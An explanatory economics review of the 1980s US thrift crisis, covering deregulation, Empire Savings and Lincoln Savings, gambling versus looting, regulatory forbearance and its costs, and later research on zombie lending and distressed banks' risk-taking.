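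The Bank Board had limited its own power to act by basing its enforcement on these lenient accounts. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent by tangible net worth, but only 71 were insolvent under the Bank Board's rules.

Congress loosened other rules. A 1980 law raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and gave federally chartered thrifts wider power to lend for land purchase, development and construction. A 1982 law removed the limit on how much thrifts could lend against a property, so a developer could borrow 100 per cent of a project's appraised value. The two laws also ended the ceilings on deposit rates, which Akerlof and Romer thought had preserved what remained of the thrifts' franchise value. Without the ceilings, a thrift could attract as much insured money as it wanted by offering a slightly higher interest rate.

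The type of owner changed as well. Until April 1982, a federally chartered thrift with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and none could hold more than 10 per cent. The Bank Board dropped these rules and let buyers contribute land or other property instead of cash. A property developer could now own a thrift that financed property development.

### Brokered deposits and construction loans

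Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, thrift assets grew by 56 per cent, from $686 billion to $1,068 billion, while commercial and savings banks grew by about 24 per cent. Thrifts attracted the money by advertising high rates, telephoning large investors from in-house "money desks" and paying brokers. Under the higher insurance limit, a broker could split a client's $1 million among the ten thrifts paying the highest rates and have all of it insured.

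The fastest-growing thrifts depended less on local savers. In June 1984, traditional retail deposits supplied over 80 per cent of funding at thrifts growing by less than 15 per cent a year, but 59 per cent at those growing by more than 50 per cent a year. Competition from insolvent thrifts also raised costs for other institutions. In Texas, even well-capitalised banks had to pay about half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere to keep their depositors, a difference that became known as the Texas premium.

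Home mortgages and other mortgage loans fell from 78 per cent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 per cent in 1986. Thrifts bought stakes in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC judged that property development did more damage. Commercial mortgages and land loans rose from 7.4 to 12.1 per cent of assets between 1982 and 1985, an increase of $78.6 billion.

A development loan could look profitable for years whatever happened to the building. In an example from the FDIC, a developer needs $1 million for two years at 12 per cent interest ($240,000), with an initial fee of 4 per cent ($40,000). The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the interest and fee out of the loan. It records the fee as income immediately and the interest as it falls due. The developer cannot miss a payment during the two years, because the thrift is making the payments. Many developers had also given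 no personal guarantee and could walk away if the project failed.

A thrift that made such loans had to keep growing, because fees from new loans hid the losses on old ones. At the fastest-growing thrifts, fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

Property prices then fell. Congress had introduced generous tax breaks for commercial property in 1981 and withdrew them in 1986, the year the price of oil halved. Texas and its neighbours, where many of the fast-growing thrifts had lent, suffered most. Between the end of 1984 and the end of 1986, the number of thrifts that were insolvent even under the Bank Board's rules rose from 71 to 225, and their combined assets rose from $14.8 billion to $68.1 billion. The government began to resolve the crisis in earnest only in 1989, when Congress abolished FSLIC and provided money to close the insolvent thrifts.

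### Empire Savings, from takeover to failure

Empire Savings and Loan, in the Dallas suburb of Mesquite, had about $13 million in assets in 1981. Spencer Blain became its chairman and chief executive in early 1982. Danny Faulkner, a local developer and former house painter, and James Toler, a former mayor of nearby Garland, were promoting condominium projects along Interstate 30, which Blain financed through Empire. According to the Fifth Circuit (1994), the federal court that heard the men's criminal appeals, Blain personally approved all of the loans.

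The scheme depended on inflated land prices. Akerlof and Romer describe how developers and thrift owners sold parcels back and forth at successively higher prices, so that a friendly appraiser could cite the latest sale as evidence of a similar parcel's value. If land worth $1 million had just sold for $3 million, a lender could advance $3 million on the plot next door and appear to be following the rules. The Fifth Circuit traced one tract from a Toler company to a firm called Statewide and then to Blain. Another tract reached him through four sales.

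Empire was short only of borrowers, because regulations limited how much a thrift could lend to any one person. It began paying finder's fees for new "developers", who needed little more than a financial statement clean enough to satisfy an examiner.

Empire and other Texas thrifts raised money by paying about one percentage point more than commercial banks for certificates of deposit, and large certificates eventually provided over 90 per cent of Empire's funding. By 1983 Empire had more than $300 million in assets, over twenty times as much as two years earlier. It failed in March 1984. According to the Dallas Observer's *Crime Pays*, prosecutors eventually charged more than 100 people over the I-30 deals, and Faulkner received a 20-year sentence.

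Empire failed before office construction in Dallas and Fort Worth peaked in 1985 and before oil prices collapsed in 1986, so its failure is hard to blame on the property crash. The Bank Board responded by limiting the growth of thrifts with too little capital, and growth across the industry fell from nearly 20 per cent in 1984 to less than 10 per cent in 1985. But thrifts had already made many of the loans that would later fail.

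### From $25 billion to $160 billion

The crisis ultimately cost just over $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion. Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, but the difference between that and the final cost is not a correct measure of what gambling cost, for several reasons.

Some of the difference is only the interest that would have built up on $25 billion borrowed in 1983. Akerlof and Romer use the interest rate on Treasury bills to convert 1982 costs to 1993 dollars, multiplying them by 2.15. This turns the $25 billion into about $54 billion, which is a fairer figure to compare with a bill that mostly fell due around 1990.

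The two estimates also cover different institutions. The $25 billion estimate covers the 415 thrifts already insolvent at the end of 1982, but some of the thrifts that failed later were solvent then, and others did not yet exist. Federal and state officials chartered nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986. A thrift that was solvent in 1982 might have lost money through risk shifting, fraud or poor judgement, but its losses did not begin with an attempt to escape insolvency.

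The $25 billion figure is also shaky, because it rests on the commission's assumption that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 per cent. At the interest rates of the early 1980s, the whole industry's shortfall at market value was more than $100 billion, though it shrank when rates later fell. If officials had sold the thrifts' mortgages when rates were at their peak, they would have locked in much larger losses.

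The insurer's lack of cash added to the cost of the crisis. In 1988 it closed or sold 222 thrifts, largely by giving buyers promissory notes, guarantees and tax advantages, which ended up costing more than paying cash would have. Some estimates made during the crisis also included money for other purposes. In *Solutions to Thrift Problems* (1989), the GAO, Congress's auditor, calculated that the insurer needed at least $85 billion more than it expected to receive over the next ten years, but $20 billion of that was to rebuild its reserves.

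The Congressional Budget Office estimated that between 1980 and 1990, failing to close thrifts in the year they first became insolvent on their books accounted for more than half of a total cost of $127 billion, in 1990 dollars. Some of the cost of delay would have arisen even if the managers had done nothing reckless. An insolvent thrift with a shortfall of $20 million still has to pay interest on the deposits its assets don't cover. At 10 per cent interest, the shortfall grows by $2 million in the first year and by slightly more each year after that.

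Mutual thrifts, whose owners had little to gain from risk, offer another comparison. Their depositors are the legal owners, so nobody holds a large block of shares that would rise sharply in value if a gamble succeeded, and owners have more difficulty taking money out. Akerlof and Romer calculated that if the whole industry had cost as much per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the total would have been slightly under $60 billion in 1993 dollars, compared with an actual $140 billion on the same basis. Between 1982 and 1987 the mutuals' assets hardly grew, while those of thrifts with shareholders more than quadrupled.

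The missing $80 billion is probably the best rough measure of what bad incentives cost, but it includes losses from looting and carelessness as well as gambling. Some of the losses could also be bad luck. If thrifts with shareholders were more common in the states where property prices crashed, they would have lost more than the mutuals even with identical managers.

### Gambling or looting

Looting means deliberately taking money out of a firm that the owners expect to fail. Akerlof and Romer thought economists had paid too much attention to gambling and too little to looting. They pointed out that many failed thrifts had failed to keep proper loan records, check what borrowers told them or even ask for an application form. An owner who hoped a loan would pay off had every reason to take these precautions.

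Their model compares V, what the thrift is worth if its owners run it properly, with M, the most they can take out of it. If M is less than V, the owners do best by running the thrift well and keeping V, but if M is greater, they do best by taking M and leaving the thrift to default. In the full model, owners can also raise M through fraud, and they subtract the expected cost of prosecution from M before comparing it with V.

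M can exceed V even in a solvent thrift. Suppose the owners put in 3 and raise 97 in deposits, ignoring interest on the deposits. If they invest in sound mortgages, the thrift is worth 3 to them. If they instead lend the whole 100 to a developer who immediately hands back 4 as interest, the thrift records a profit of 4 and pays it to them as a dividend, which is 1 more than they put in. Its accounts still show a loan of 100 and deposits of 97, so it meets a 3 per cent capital requirement.

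If the building turns out to be worth 60, the insurer must pay 37 to make the depositors whole. The owners gained 1 and the other 36 was lost on the building, but the owners had no reason to care about that loss because they already had their money. Lower capital requirements make this easier, because the owners in the example gain whenever the overstated profit is greater than their original stake. New thrifts could start with a stake of only 0.15 per cent, so a very small overstatement is enough.

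The model assumes no uncertainty at all, which sharpens the contrast with gambling.

| | Gambling for resurrection | Looting |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the owners prefer | The bet wins and the thrift survives | The thrift fails after they have taken the money |
| When the owners profit | Later, and only if the bet wins | Now, whatever happens later |
| Interest in the quality of loans | Some, since bad loans reduce the winnings | None |
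| Condition of the thrift at the start | Insolvent or close to it | Possibly solvent |

Akerlof and Romer propose testing whether a thrift made loans that no reasonable person could have expected to pay off under any circumstances, but that brought in a lot of money at the time. They thought Empire met this test, and so did FCA, a Californian thrift that grew to $34 billion in assets and by one account would lend to any developer willing to pay 20 per cent interest plus fees. Only borrowers with hopeless projects, or no intention of repaying, were likely to accept such terms.

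In comments published with Akerlof and Romer's article, the economist Robert Hall objected that they had shown owners exaggerating profits but mostly not pocketing the money. The article's account of Empire did not mention whether its owners received anything. Managers caught up in a frenzy of bad lending might have behaved the same way and gained very little.

Court testimony provides some evidence that money reached Blain, the person in charge of Empire. The Fifth Circuit noted that the exact amount he received was unclear, but that one of the scheme's promoters had put it at $16.1 million. He may not have kept all of it.

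A judge reached a similar view of Lincoln Savings in California, which belonged to the developer Charles Keating's company, American Continental. Regional regulators recommended seizing Lincoln in May 1987, but the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Bank Board's chairman ordered a new audit instead. The government did not take over Lincoln until April 1989. When Keating challenged the seizure, Judge Stanley Sporkin upheld it, citing at least twelve transactions that had enriched American Continental at the expense of Lincoln's customers. Sporkin wrote that the conduct of Keating and other executives "amounted to a looting of Lincoln" (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

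It is much harder to say how common looting was. Akerlof and Romer listed just over 100 thrifts that investigators suspected of fraud and found that resolving them had cost about $54 billion. That total includes any honest losses at those thrifts, and some of it may date from the 1970s. But the list omits Empire and other cases that prosecutors had taken up earlier, and looting that stayed within the law might never have prompted an investigation.

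Gregory Mankiw, the other commentator, doubted that gambling and looting could be separated as motives. An owner taking a desperate gamble would be wise to loot as much as possible in the meantime, in case the gamble fails. Mankiw also thought it was too easy to call a loan hopeless after it had failed. If the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, the owners of Texas thrifts might have been praised for their foresight. His warning is fair for ordinary Texas property loans, but less persuasive for a thrift like Empire, which failed while developers in Dallas were still building.

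The thrifts may have partly caused their own bad luck in property. In another model, Akerlof and Romer suppose that some developers don't know how many people are moving to the city, so they judge demand from the price of land. Looters' loans push up the price, and these developers take the rise as a sign to build. If only 10 per cent of developers know the true demand, the price rises ten times as much as it would if they all did. Developers in Dallas do seem to have ignored some warnings. In 1985, with 23 per cent of offices empty, developers in Dallas and Fort Worth built about 20 million square feet more, compared with 3.5 million in Houston, which had a similar vacancy rate.

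Houston depended much more on oil, which may explain part of the difference. Hall also thought the model required developers to be remarkably naive, since the trade press reported vacancy rates.

### What share prices and closure costs showed

If weak thrifts were exploiting deposit insurance, their shareholders should have gained when the thrifts took more risk. Brewer (1992) tested this on 63 thrifts and thrift holding companies with traded shares, using data from 1981 to 1987. He ranked them by risk of failure and compared the riskiest 40 per cent with the safest 40 per cent. His measure of risk was how far returns would have to fall below average, relative to their usual variation, to wipe out shareholders' equity.

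Brewer found that a high-risk thrift's shares made a one-time gain when it moved money from home mortgages into commercial mortgages, land and development loans, or business and consumer loans. Among low-risk thrifts, there was no statistically significant relationship between such moves and share returns. If the new loans had simply been good investments, the safer thrifts' shares should have risen too. The difference suggests that investors expected the deposit insurer to bear some of the risk.

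Brewer's result also counts against looting as the main explanation at these thrifts, because outside shareholders benefit from a subsidised gamble but not from a controlling owner who diverts the money. But a thrift owned entirely by one developer had no traded shares, so the test left out some of the most likely looters.

One weakness is that Brewer used share returns both to rank the thrifts and to measure the effect of risk. Brewer and Mondschean later avoided this by dividing 75 thrift organisations into those with capital above and below 3 per cent of assets. Between 1987 and 1989, buying more junk bonds (high-interest debt from companies with poor credit) raised share returns in the low-capital group and had no significant effect in the other.

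They also looked at the interest rates thrifts paid on certificates of deposit over $100,000, which insurance did not fully cover. Holders demanded higher rates from thrifts with more junk bonds or more land and development loans. For junk bonds, the higher rates appeared before prices fell in 1989, so investors had recognised the danger in advance. The evidence on land loans is weaker, because the property market in the Southwest had already collapsed by 1987.

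These results support risk shifting, which is broader than gambling for resurrection. As in the option calculation, a thrift's shares could gain even from a fairly priced risky asset. Whether the loans had a poor average return, or whether managers made them in the hope of rescuing the thrift, cannot be determined from the share prices. The high-risk thrifts' portfolios also differed only modestly from those of the low-risk thrifts. At the end of 1987, land and development loans made up 3.7 per cent of assets at the high-risk thrifts and 2.7 per cent at the low-risk ones. The high-risk thrifts differed more clearly in their thin capital, which was already lower than the others' in 1984.

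In *Moral Hazard and the Thrift Crisis*, Barth, Bartholomew and Labich (1989) studied what made failed thrifts expensive to close. Among thrifts resolved in 1988, those that had moved further into nontraditional activities cost more to resolve, as did those that had received more forbearance from the insurer. Land and development loans in particular were associated with larger losses. Because the study covered only failures, it could not show how many weak thrifts had taken the same risks and recovered, or had kept to home loans and waited. In a 1991 book, Barth concluded that delays in closing or reorganising weak thrifts had added more to the losses than deregulation had.

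The causes of those losses also changed during the decade. *Determinants of Thrift Institution Resolution Costs* (1990) examined thrifts resolved between 1980 and 1988 and found that the factors explaining the cost of the later failures differed significantly from those explaining the cost of the earlier ones. This is consistent with the industry losing money first on old mortgages and then much more on new loans.

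## Why supervisors leave insolvent banks open

An insolvent bank can gamble only while officials let it stay open, and those officials often know it is in trouble. Kane saw this as joint gambling by regulators and banks, and also worked out when an official benefits from hiding an insolvency.

### What an official gains by waiting

When an official closes a bank, its hidden loss becomes public. Somebody must then find the money to repay depositors, and voters will ask why nobody acted sooner. An official who waits may leave these problems to a successor.

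Kane reduced this choice to three possible outcomes for an official's career. The official can admit the insolvency and deal with it. An official who hides it may make a "clean getaway" to another job before anyone finds out, or may still be in office when the fund collapses. Suppose the getaway is worth 6 to the official, admitting the problem is worth 3 and a collapse is worth 2, which are the proportions in Kane's own example. If p is the chance of a getaway, an official who cares only about their career will hide the insolvency when

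6p + 2(1 − p) > 3,

or whenever p is greater than one in four. Such an official would attempt a cover-up that fails seven times in ten.

The insurer's loss affects this decision only through the official's reputation. A bigger loss makes both an admission and a collapse more damaging to the official. If it lowers the value of each by a fifth, to 2.4 and 1.6, the official will hide the insolvency even when the chance of a getaway is only 19 per cent. An official who would have admitted a small loss may therefore hide a large one. But Kane also thought the risk of discovery rises faster the longer a cover-up lasts.

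To show the incentive clearly, Kane assumed that officials were selfish and short-sighted, but honest officials may also delay closing insolvent banks. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992) write in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* that leniency also appealed to policymakers in the early 1980s because they hoped interest rates would fall and because the thrifts' insurer could not afford to close many thrifts.

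Only Congress could supply the money the insurer needed. Romer and Weingast blamed Congress for much of the delay, because legislators had pressed regulators to go easy on thrifts. The owners of a failing thrift stood to gain a great deal from staying open a few more years, while the cost to any one taxpayer was small and far off. According to Thomson's *The Cost of Buying Time* (1993), Congress did not authorise new money for the insurer until 1987, when it provided $10.8 billion. Kane and Yu estimated that at the end of that year, the debts of insolvent thrifts exceeded the market value of their assets by about $46 billion.

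### Warnings in Ohio and Maryland

Kane's best evidence that officials knew about insolvencies and let them continue comes from two state-level insurance funds that collapsed in the spring of 1985. Later legislative investigations and lawsuits made public what examiners had told their superiors.

In Ohio, the trouble at Home State Savings Bank came from its dealings with ESM, a small securities firm in Florida. In June 1982 Home State borrowed $84 million from ESM and gave it as collateral securities that had cost Home State $209 million. If ESM failed to return them, Home State stood to lose the $125 million difference. Its own net worth was less than $12 million, and the fund that insured it and the state's other member thrifts had only about $65 million.

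A state examiner, Sylvester Hentschel, set out most of these figures in a memo in February 1983. Hentschel had held the examination report past its deadline so that it would reach the incoming superintendent, and warned of a "veritable time-bomb" at the thrift. But the superintendent's office regularly overrode the examiners' recommendations until early 1985. State officials allowed Home State to open new branches, and the insurance fund approved every dividend the thrift asked to pay. Home State's managers repeatedly promised to reduce their dealings with ESM but then avoided doing so. The thrift's assets grew from $562 million at the end of 1982 to $1.4 billion two years later. When ESM failed in March 1985, Home State lost about $145 million.

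Officials in Maryland had similar warnings about Old Court Savings and Loan, which was attracting deposits with high interest rates and lending the money for construction. State examiners reported many irregularities in May 1983. In August 1984 the insurance fund's staff recommended ordering Old Court to stop making new construction and land loans, and in December a committee of the fund unanimously recommended a formal order. In February 1985 the board agreed to issue one, but it never did.

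After Ohio's fund collapsed in March, the Maryland fund's managers persuaded the governor's administration to block a bill requiring thrifts to say in their advertisements that the state did not guarantee their deposits. In late April the managers told the governor that a new chief executive would solve Old Court's problems. Two weeks later a state-appointed conservator was running the thrift. By January 1986 officials estimated its losses at $208 million.

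These records show that senior officials had been warned, but not why they failed to act. Some may have believed the managers' promises, or feared that a crackdown would start a run. Kane was also studying funds that had collapsed, where ignored warnings are easiest to find. Officials and insurers do not always wait. In North Carolina, a well-funded private insurer urged its member thrifts to apply for federal insurance at once and wound itself down without a crisis. The politicians in charge also suffered setbacks after the cover-ups, as the governors of Ohio and Maryland both later sought nominations for federal office and lost.

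### What delay cost the thrift insurer

DeGennaro and Thomson treated forbearance as a bet that officials made on the taxpayers' behalf, and calculated whether it had paid off. At the end of 1979, 996 of the 4,038 federally insured thrifts failed to meet their capital requirements. DeGennaro and Thomson followed 952 of them until July 1992, leaving out the 44 that closed or merged during 1980.

DeGennaro and Thomson first estimated what it would have cost to close all 952 thrifts in 1980. They revalued each type of asset and debt at current interest rates, which made old mortgages worth less than the accounts showed. By this method, all but 55 of the thrifts were insolvent. Including legal and administrative costs, prompt closure would have cost an estimated $8.4 billion, or $14.7 billion on their most pessimistic assumptions.

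DeGennaro and Thomson then added up what officials had actually spent. By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of the thrifts directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Much of this spending came years after June 1980, so they used interest rates on government bonds to convert it to its value at that date.

| | Cost in 1980 terms |
|---|---|
| Closing all 952 thrifts in 1980 | $8.4 billion |
| The same, on the most pessimistic assumptions | $14.7 billion |
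| Closing 361 of them later | $20.3 billion |

The last figure excludes thrifts that were still open but likely to fail, as well as 103 that had merged into institutions that later failed. Those failures cost a total of $12.1 billion in 1980 terms, though some of that cost was attributable to the acquiring institutions.

Officials lost this bet even though interest rates fell sharply after 1982, as they had hoped. Thomson points out that a thrift loses more when rates rise than it gains when they fall, because borrowers keep their low-rate mortgages when rates rise but can refinance when rates fall.

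The comparison does not show how much reckless lending cost, because part of the measured cost of delay came from rising interest rates. Rates rose steeply between 1980 and 1981, which further reduced the value of mortgages the thrifts already held. If the government had closed the thrifts in 1980 and sold their mortgages, the buyers would have borne that loss.

DeGennaro and Thomson's method does avoid one weakness of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, which attributed more than half the cost of the thrift crisis to delay. That estimate covered only thrifts that eventually failed, so it left out what the government would have spent closing thrifts that recovered after being left open.

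Recoveries among insolvent thrifts were fairly common but often slight. DeGennaro and Thomson cite a government study of 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, but only 25 had capital above 3 per cent of assets. Another 80 were still insolvent, and the remaining 77 had merged, closed or needed help from the insurer.

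Kane and Yu found a further cost in their study of 1985 to 1989. A thrift whose debts exceed its assets can operate only because the insurer backs it, so the insurer is in effect supplying the missing equity, which came to $31.8 billion at the end of 1985. A private investor would expect a return for taking such a risk. At 20 per cent a year, which Kane and Yu considered conservative, the insurer was giving up about $6.4 billion annually.

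Delay also cost money in a later banking crisis. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 commercial banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that waiting had cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 per cent of the total cost of the closures. On average, the banks closed 12 to 18 months after their capital fell below the threshold that Cole and White propose for closure.

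### When banks doubt the supervisor's threat

A supervisor who is reluctant to intervene may end up having to do so more often. *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) models a supervisor who tells a group of weak banks to raise capital. If a bank refuses, the supervisor can either force new capital into it, which takes control away from its owners, or leave it alone and hope it recovers.

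Suppose raising capital costs a bank's owners 1, because some of the benefit goes to the deposit insurer. If they refuse and the supervisor intervenes, they lose that 1 and also control of the bank, which is worth 3 to them. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, they lose nothing. Their expected loss from refusing is therefore 4 times the chance of intervention, so they are indifferent between raising capital and refusing when that chance is one in four.

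The supervisor weighs the immediate drawbacks of stepping in, including political embarrassment, against the damage weak banks might do later. That damage grows faster as more banks stay weak, so even a reluctant supervisor will act if enough of them refuse. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for 100 weak banks and two supervisors, one more reluctant to intervene than the other.

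| | Lower cost of intervening | Higher cost of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that raise capital themselves | 80 | 40 |
| Banks the supervisor recapitalises | 5 | 15 |
| Banks left without enough capital | 15 | 45 |

Both supervisors step in at a quarter of the banks that refuse, but the reluctant one does so only when 60 banks refuse, compared with 20 for the other. The reluctant supervisor therefore intervenes three times as often and still leaves three times as many banks short of capital. If a supervisor could bind itself to act against every bank that refused, all 100 would comply and it would never have to act.

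In this version of the model, each bank that complies makes it safer for another to refuse, because the supervisor has less to worry about. Martynova and colleagues show that the opposite can happen when the cost of intervening rises very steeply, for instance because the insurer is running out of money. Each refusal then makes the supervisor less likely to act against the others, and banks may all refuse together because there are too many for the supervisor to deal with. The thrift insurer was in a similar position in the 1980s.

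Martynova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested the model's predictions. They cite more direct evidence for its assumption that intervening is politically damaging. Studies find that governments in both rich and emerging economies are less likely to act on a distressed bank before an election.

### Renewing loans that borrowers cannot repay

A bank can hide its losses by lending more to borrowers who cannot repay. Suppose a bank with recorded equity of 3 has lent 10 to a firm that could repay only 6. If the bank demands repayment, it must record a loss of 4, and its equity falls to minus 1. If the bank instead lends the firm another 0.5 to pay this year's interest, the firm hands the money straight back, and the bank records a loan of 10.5 and income of 0.5. Its recorded equity rises to 3.5, although the firm can still repay only 6.

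Renewing a struggling firm's loan is usually a more passive strategy than the insolvent bank's property venture, because the bank keeps a risk it already has and puts off admitting a loss. Its owners still benefit from the delay, since the firm might recover and the insurer bears most of any further decline. But if the bank lends the firm fresh money for a desperate expansion, it is making a new bet. A renewed loan is poor evidence that a bank is gambling, because even a lender using only its own money might extend a loan if the borrower's difficulties looked temporary and seizing the property would bring in less.

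Japan provided the best-known evidence of such lending after its property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, found that Japanese firms in poor financial condition were more likely to receive additional bank credit. The pattern was stronger at banks whose reported capital was close to the legal minimum, which suggests that the banks were trying to avoid recording losses. If they had just been patient with good customers, their own capital should have mattered less.

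In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) studied how lending to "zombie" firms affected other companies. They classified a firm as a zombie if it paid unusually little interest on its debt. Cheap credit lets such a firm keep its workers and sell at prices that would otherwise put it out of business, which reduces the profits of healthier competitors. In industries with more zombies, the healthy firms invested less and added fewer jobs. Industries declining for other reasons might show some of the same pattern, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the lending caused.

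Research on Europe after its debt crisis has produced the same disagreement. In *Whatever It Takes* (2019), Acharya, Eisert and colleagues found that banks still short of capital after 2012 lent to zombie firms, which saved the money instead of investing or hiring, and that creditworthy firms in the same industries suffered. In *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2022), Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini also found that weak Italian banks were less likely to cut off credit to nonviable firms. But they found almost no effect on the growth of healthier firms, and argued that earlier studies had not properly separated the effect of zombie lending from other causes. The evidence that weak banks keep lending to zombie firms is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much this harms other firms.

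In the United States, the recent argument is about commercial property. Higher interest rates and working from home reduced the value of many buildings after 2022. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* that 14 per cent of commercial property loans, and 44 per cent of office loans, exceeded the value of the property behind them. They found evidence that banks were hiding losses through "extend and pretend", giving borrowers more time to avoid admitting that loans had gone bad. They found more of this at banks closer to insolvency and at those with lenient state supervisors, as Kane's account of officials would predict.

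Crosignani and Prazad (2024), in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, reached a similar conclusion using supervisors' records of individual loans. They estimate that the practice reduced new commercial property lending by about 5 per cent from early 2022. It also left banks with a "maturity wall" of property loans due for repayment soon, equal to 27 per cent of their capital at the end of 2023.

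The newest study, *Pretend or Amend?* (Glancy 2026), disputes this. It also uses detailed supervisory data, and finds that banks mostly extended loans to borrowers with temporary payment problems. After several American banks failed in the spring of 2023, lenders required more income from the property and larger repayments before agreeing to an extension, and the extended loans then performed well. A bank that only wanted to hide a loss would have little reason to ask a struggling borrower for more money.

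The Real Deal's *“Extend and pretend” is not real, Fed economist says* (2026) reports that Glancy's finding concerns big banks, so the finding is weaker evidence about smaller ones. *Regional Banks and CRE Risks* (2025) presents evidence that regional banks were lowering their standards to renew distressed loans, and that reported late payments understated the risk from loans without enough collateral by a factor of four. Extending and pretending may well be common at weak regional banks and rare at large ones, but that would not explain why Crosignani and Prazad disagree with Glancy.

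### The case for waiting

Verner (2026) points out in *Supervising Failing Banks* that critics fault bank supervisors for being too strict as well as for waiting too long. Waiting can be sensible when a loss is likely to reverse, and some of the thrifts' losses did. Kane and Yu, who opposed forbearance, found that between 1985 and 1988, delaying action by up to a year would have reduced the insurer's shortfall about as often as it increased it, not counting side effects such as the harm to healthy competitors. In 1992, the economists George Benston and Mike Carhill concluded from the same thrift reports that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers, largely because many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks.

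Closing many banks at once can also deprive sound borrowers of credit. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* tests this argument by comparing American states during the thrift crisis. States with more lenient regulators might have been in worse shape to begin with, so the study relies on a difference dating from the 1800s, when only some states adopted a type of savings bank that later came under the FDIC. The FDIC was better funded than the thrift insurer and less lenient, so states without these savings banks saw more leniency. Those states had more lending and property activity at first, but after the leniency ended in 1989 they suffered larger falls in credit, property and economic growth. The study estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–91. These results depend on the two groups of states not differing in other important ways, which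 is a strong assumption because the savings banks were concentrated in the Northeast.

A supervisor known for acting quickly can also frighten depositors into withdrawing. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2018) models a bank whose uninsured depositors start to withdraw after bad news, while the regulator watches the withdrawals to decide when to step in. If the regulator will tolerate only a few withdrawals, depositors rush to get out before it steps in, so runs become more common. This is a serious objection to very early action at a bank with many uninsured deposits, but it has little force where all the depositors are insured.

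In Kane and Yu's view, even a careful private insurer would sometimes delay closing an insolvent bank if the bank was worth more as a going business than in pieces and the insurer could not sell it immediately. But the insurer would demand shares in the bank, or the right to buy them cheaply, so that it profited from any recovery. The thrift insurer seldom did this, so nearly all the gain from a recovery went to the thrift's owners.

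## Whether distressed banks really gamble

Most of the evidence from the thrift crisis concerns institutions that failed. The Empire Savings case produced criminal trials and a long court opinion, but a weak bank that cut its dividend, sold some loans and recovered left only a few lines in its quarterly reports. To find out whether distress makes banks gamble, researchers have to look at what all the weak banks did next, including those that survived.

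### Telling new bets from old losses

A fair test needs a measure of distress, a measure of the risk that managers chose, and, hardest to get, a way to separate new bets from the effects of old ones. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 6 made some property loans three years ago, and those loans now lose 3 of their value. The bank's equity halves, more of its borrowers fall behind and its earnings become more volatile. All the usual measures of risk go up, although the managers haven't made any new loans. A researcher who only compared weak banks with strong ones would find the weak ones riskier and might mistake this for gambling.

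Studies can also miss gambling, or the desire to gamble. A bank whose lenders have lost confidence may shrink because it cannot raise money, and so look cautious even if its owners want to gamble. Banks that gamble and lose quickly also drop out of the data, so the banks that remain are those that were careful or lucky.

### The average distressed bank

The broadest test is by Ben-David and colleagues, who used the quarterly reports that American commercial banks must file. Their data cover 15,915 banks between 1985 and 1994 and 8,131 between 2005 and 2014, and each period included a banking crisis.

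They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures at once. One was equity as a share of assets, with a cut-off of about 6 per cent in the first decade and 7.7 per cent in the second. The other was the Z-score, a rough measure of how far a bank is from default:

Z = (average return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

The average and standard deviation cover four quarters. If a bank has equity of 5 per cent of assets and loses an average of 0.2 per cent of assets a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its Z-score is (5 − 0.2) / 0.4, or 12. Its return would have to fall 12 standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. The cut-off for the bottom tenth was about 18 in the first decade and 31 in the second.

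Only 3 to 4 per cent of the quarterly observations met both tests for distress. A distressed bank was over 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than a comparable healthier one. The three-year failure rate for all banks was about 2 per cent.

If these banks were gambling, they should have borrowed more and bought riskier assets. Instead, their equity ratios rose over the next year by about 0.80 percentage points in the first decade and 0.55 in the second, compared with other banks at the same time. Those are large increases for banks whose equity averaged only 4.3 and 5.7 per cent of assets in those decades. The banks were also losing about 7 per cent of their equity every quarter, so their ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing.

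The improvement was smaller in the global financial crisis. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), a revised version of the study, finds an improvement of about 0.8 points outside the crisis years. Between 2009 and 2011, it was only about 0.3 points for distressed banks that received no government capital.

| Change over the next year, compared with other banks | 1985–1994 | 2009–2011 |
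|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% | −5.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −7.4% |

In the first decade, distressed banks' deposits fell by about 9 per cent and the interest rates they paid depositors fell slightly, whereas the insolvent thrifts of the 1980s were notorious for bidding up rates to attract money. The distressed banks also cut dividends by about a quarter. They raised new equity, mostly from parent companies, although the theory of debt overhang predicts that owners will refuse to put money into a weak bank.

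Most measures of risk also improved. In the first decade, distressed banks' Z-scores more than doubled, their earnings became steadier and a larger share of their loans performed. In the second, they reduced their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. They also lent less to their own executives, an obvious way to hide a bad bet from outsiders.

Part of this improvement is automatic. A bank joins the distressed group partly because its earnings have just swung widely. Once the worst quarters drop out of the calculation, its measured volatility falls and its Z-score rises, whatever the managers do. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since most of the risk measures kept improving in the second year. Still, the cuts in lending and dividends are better evidence, because someone had to decide to make them.

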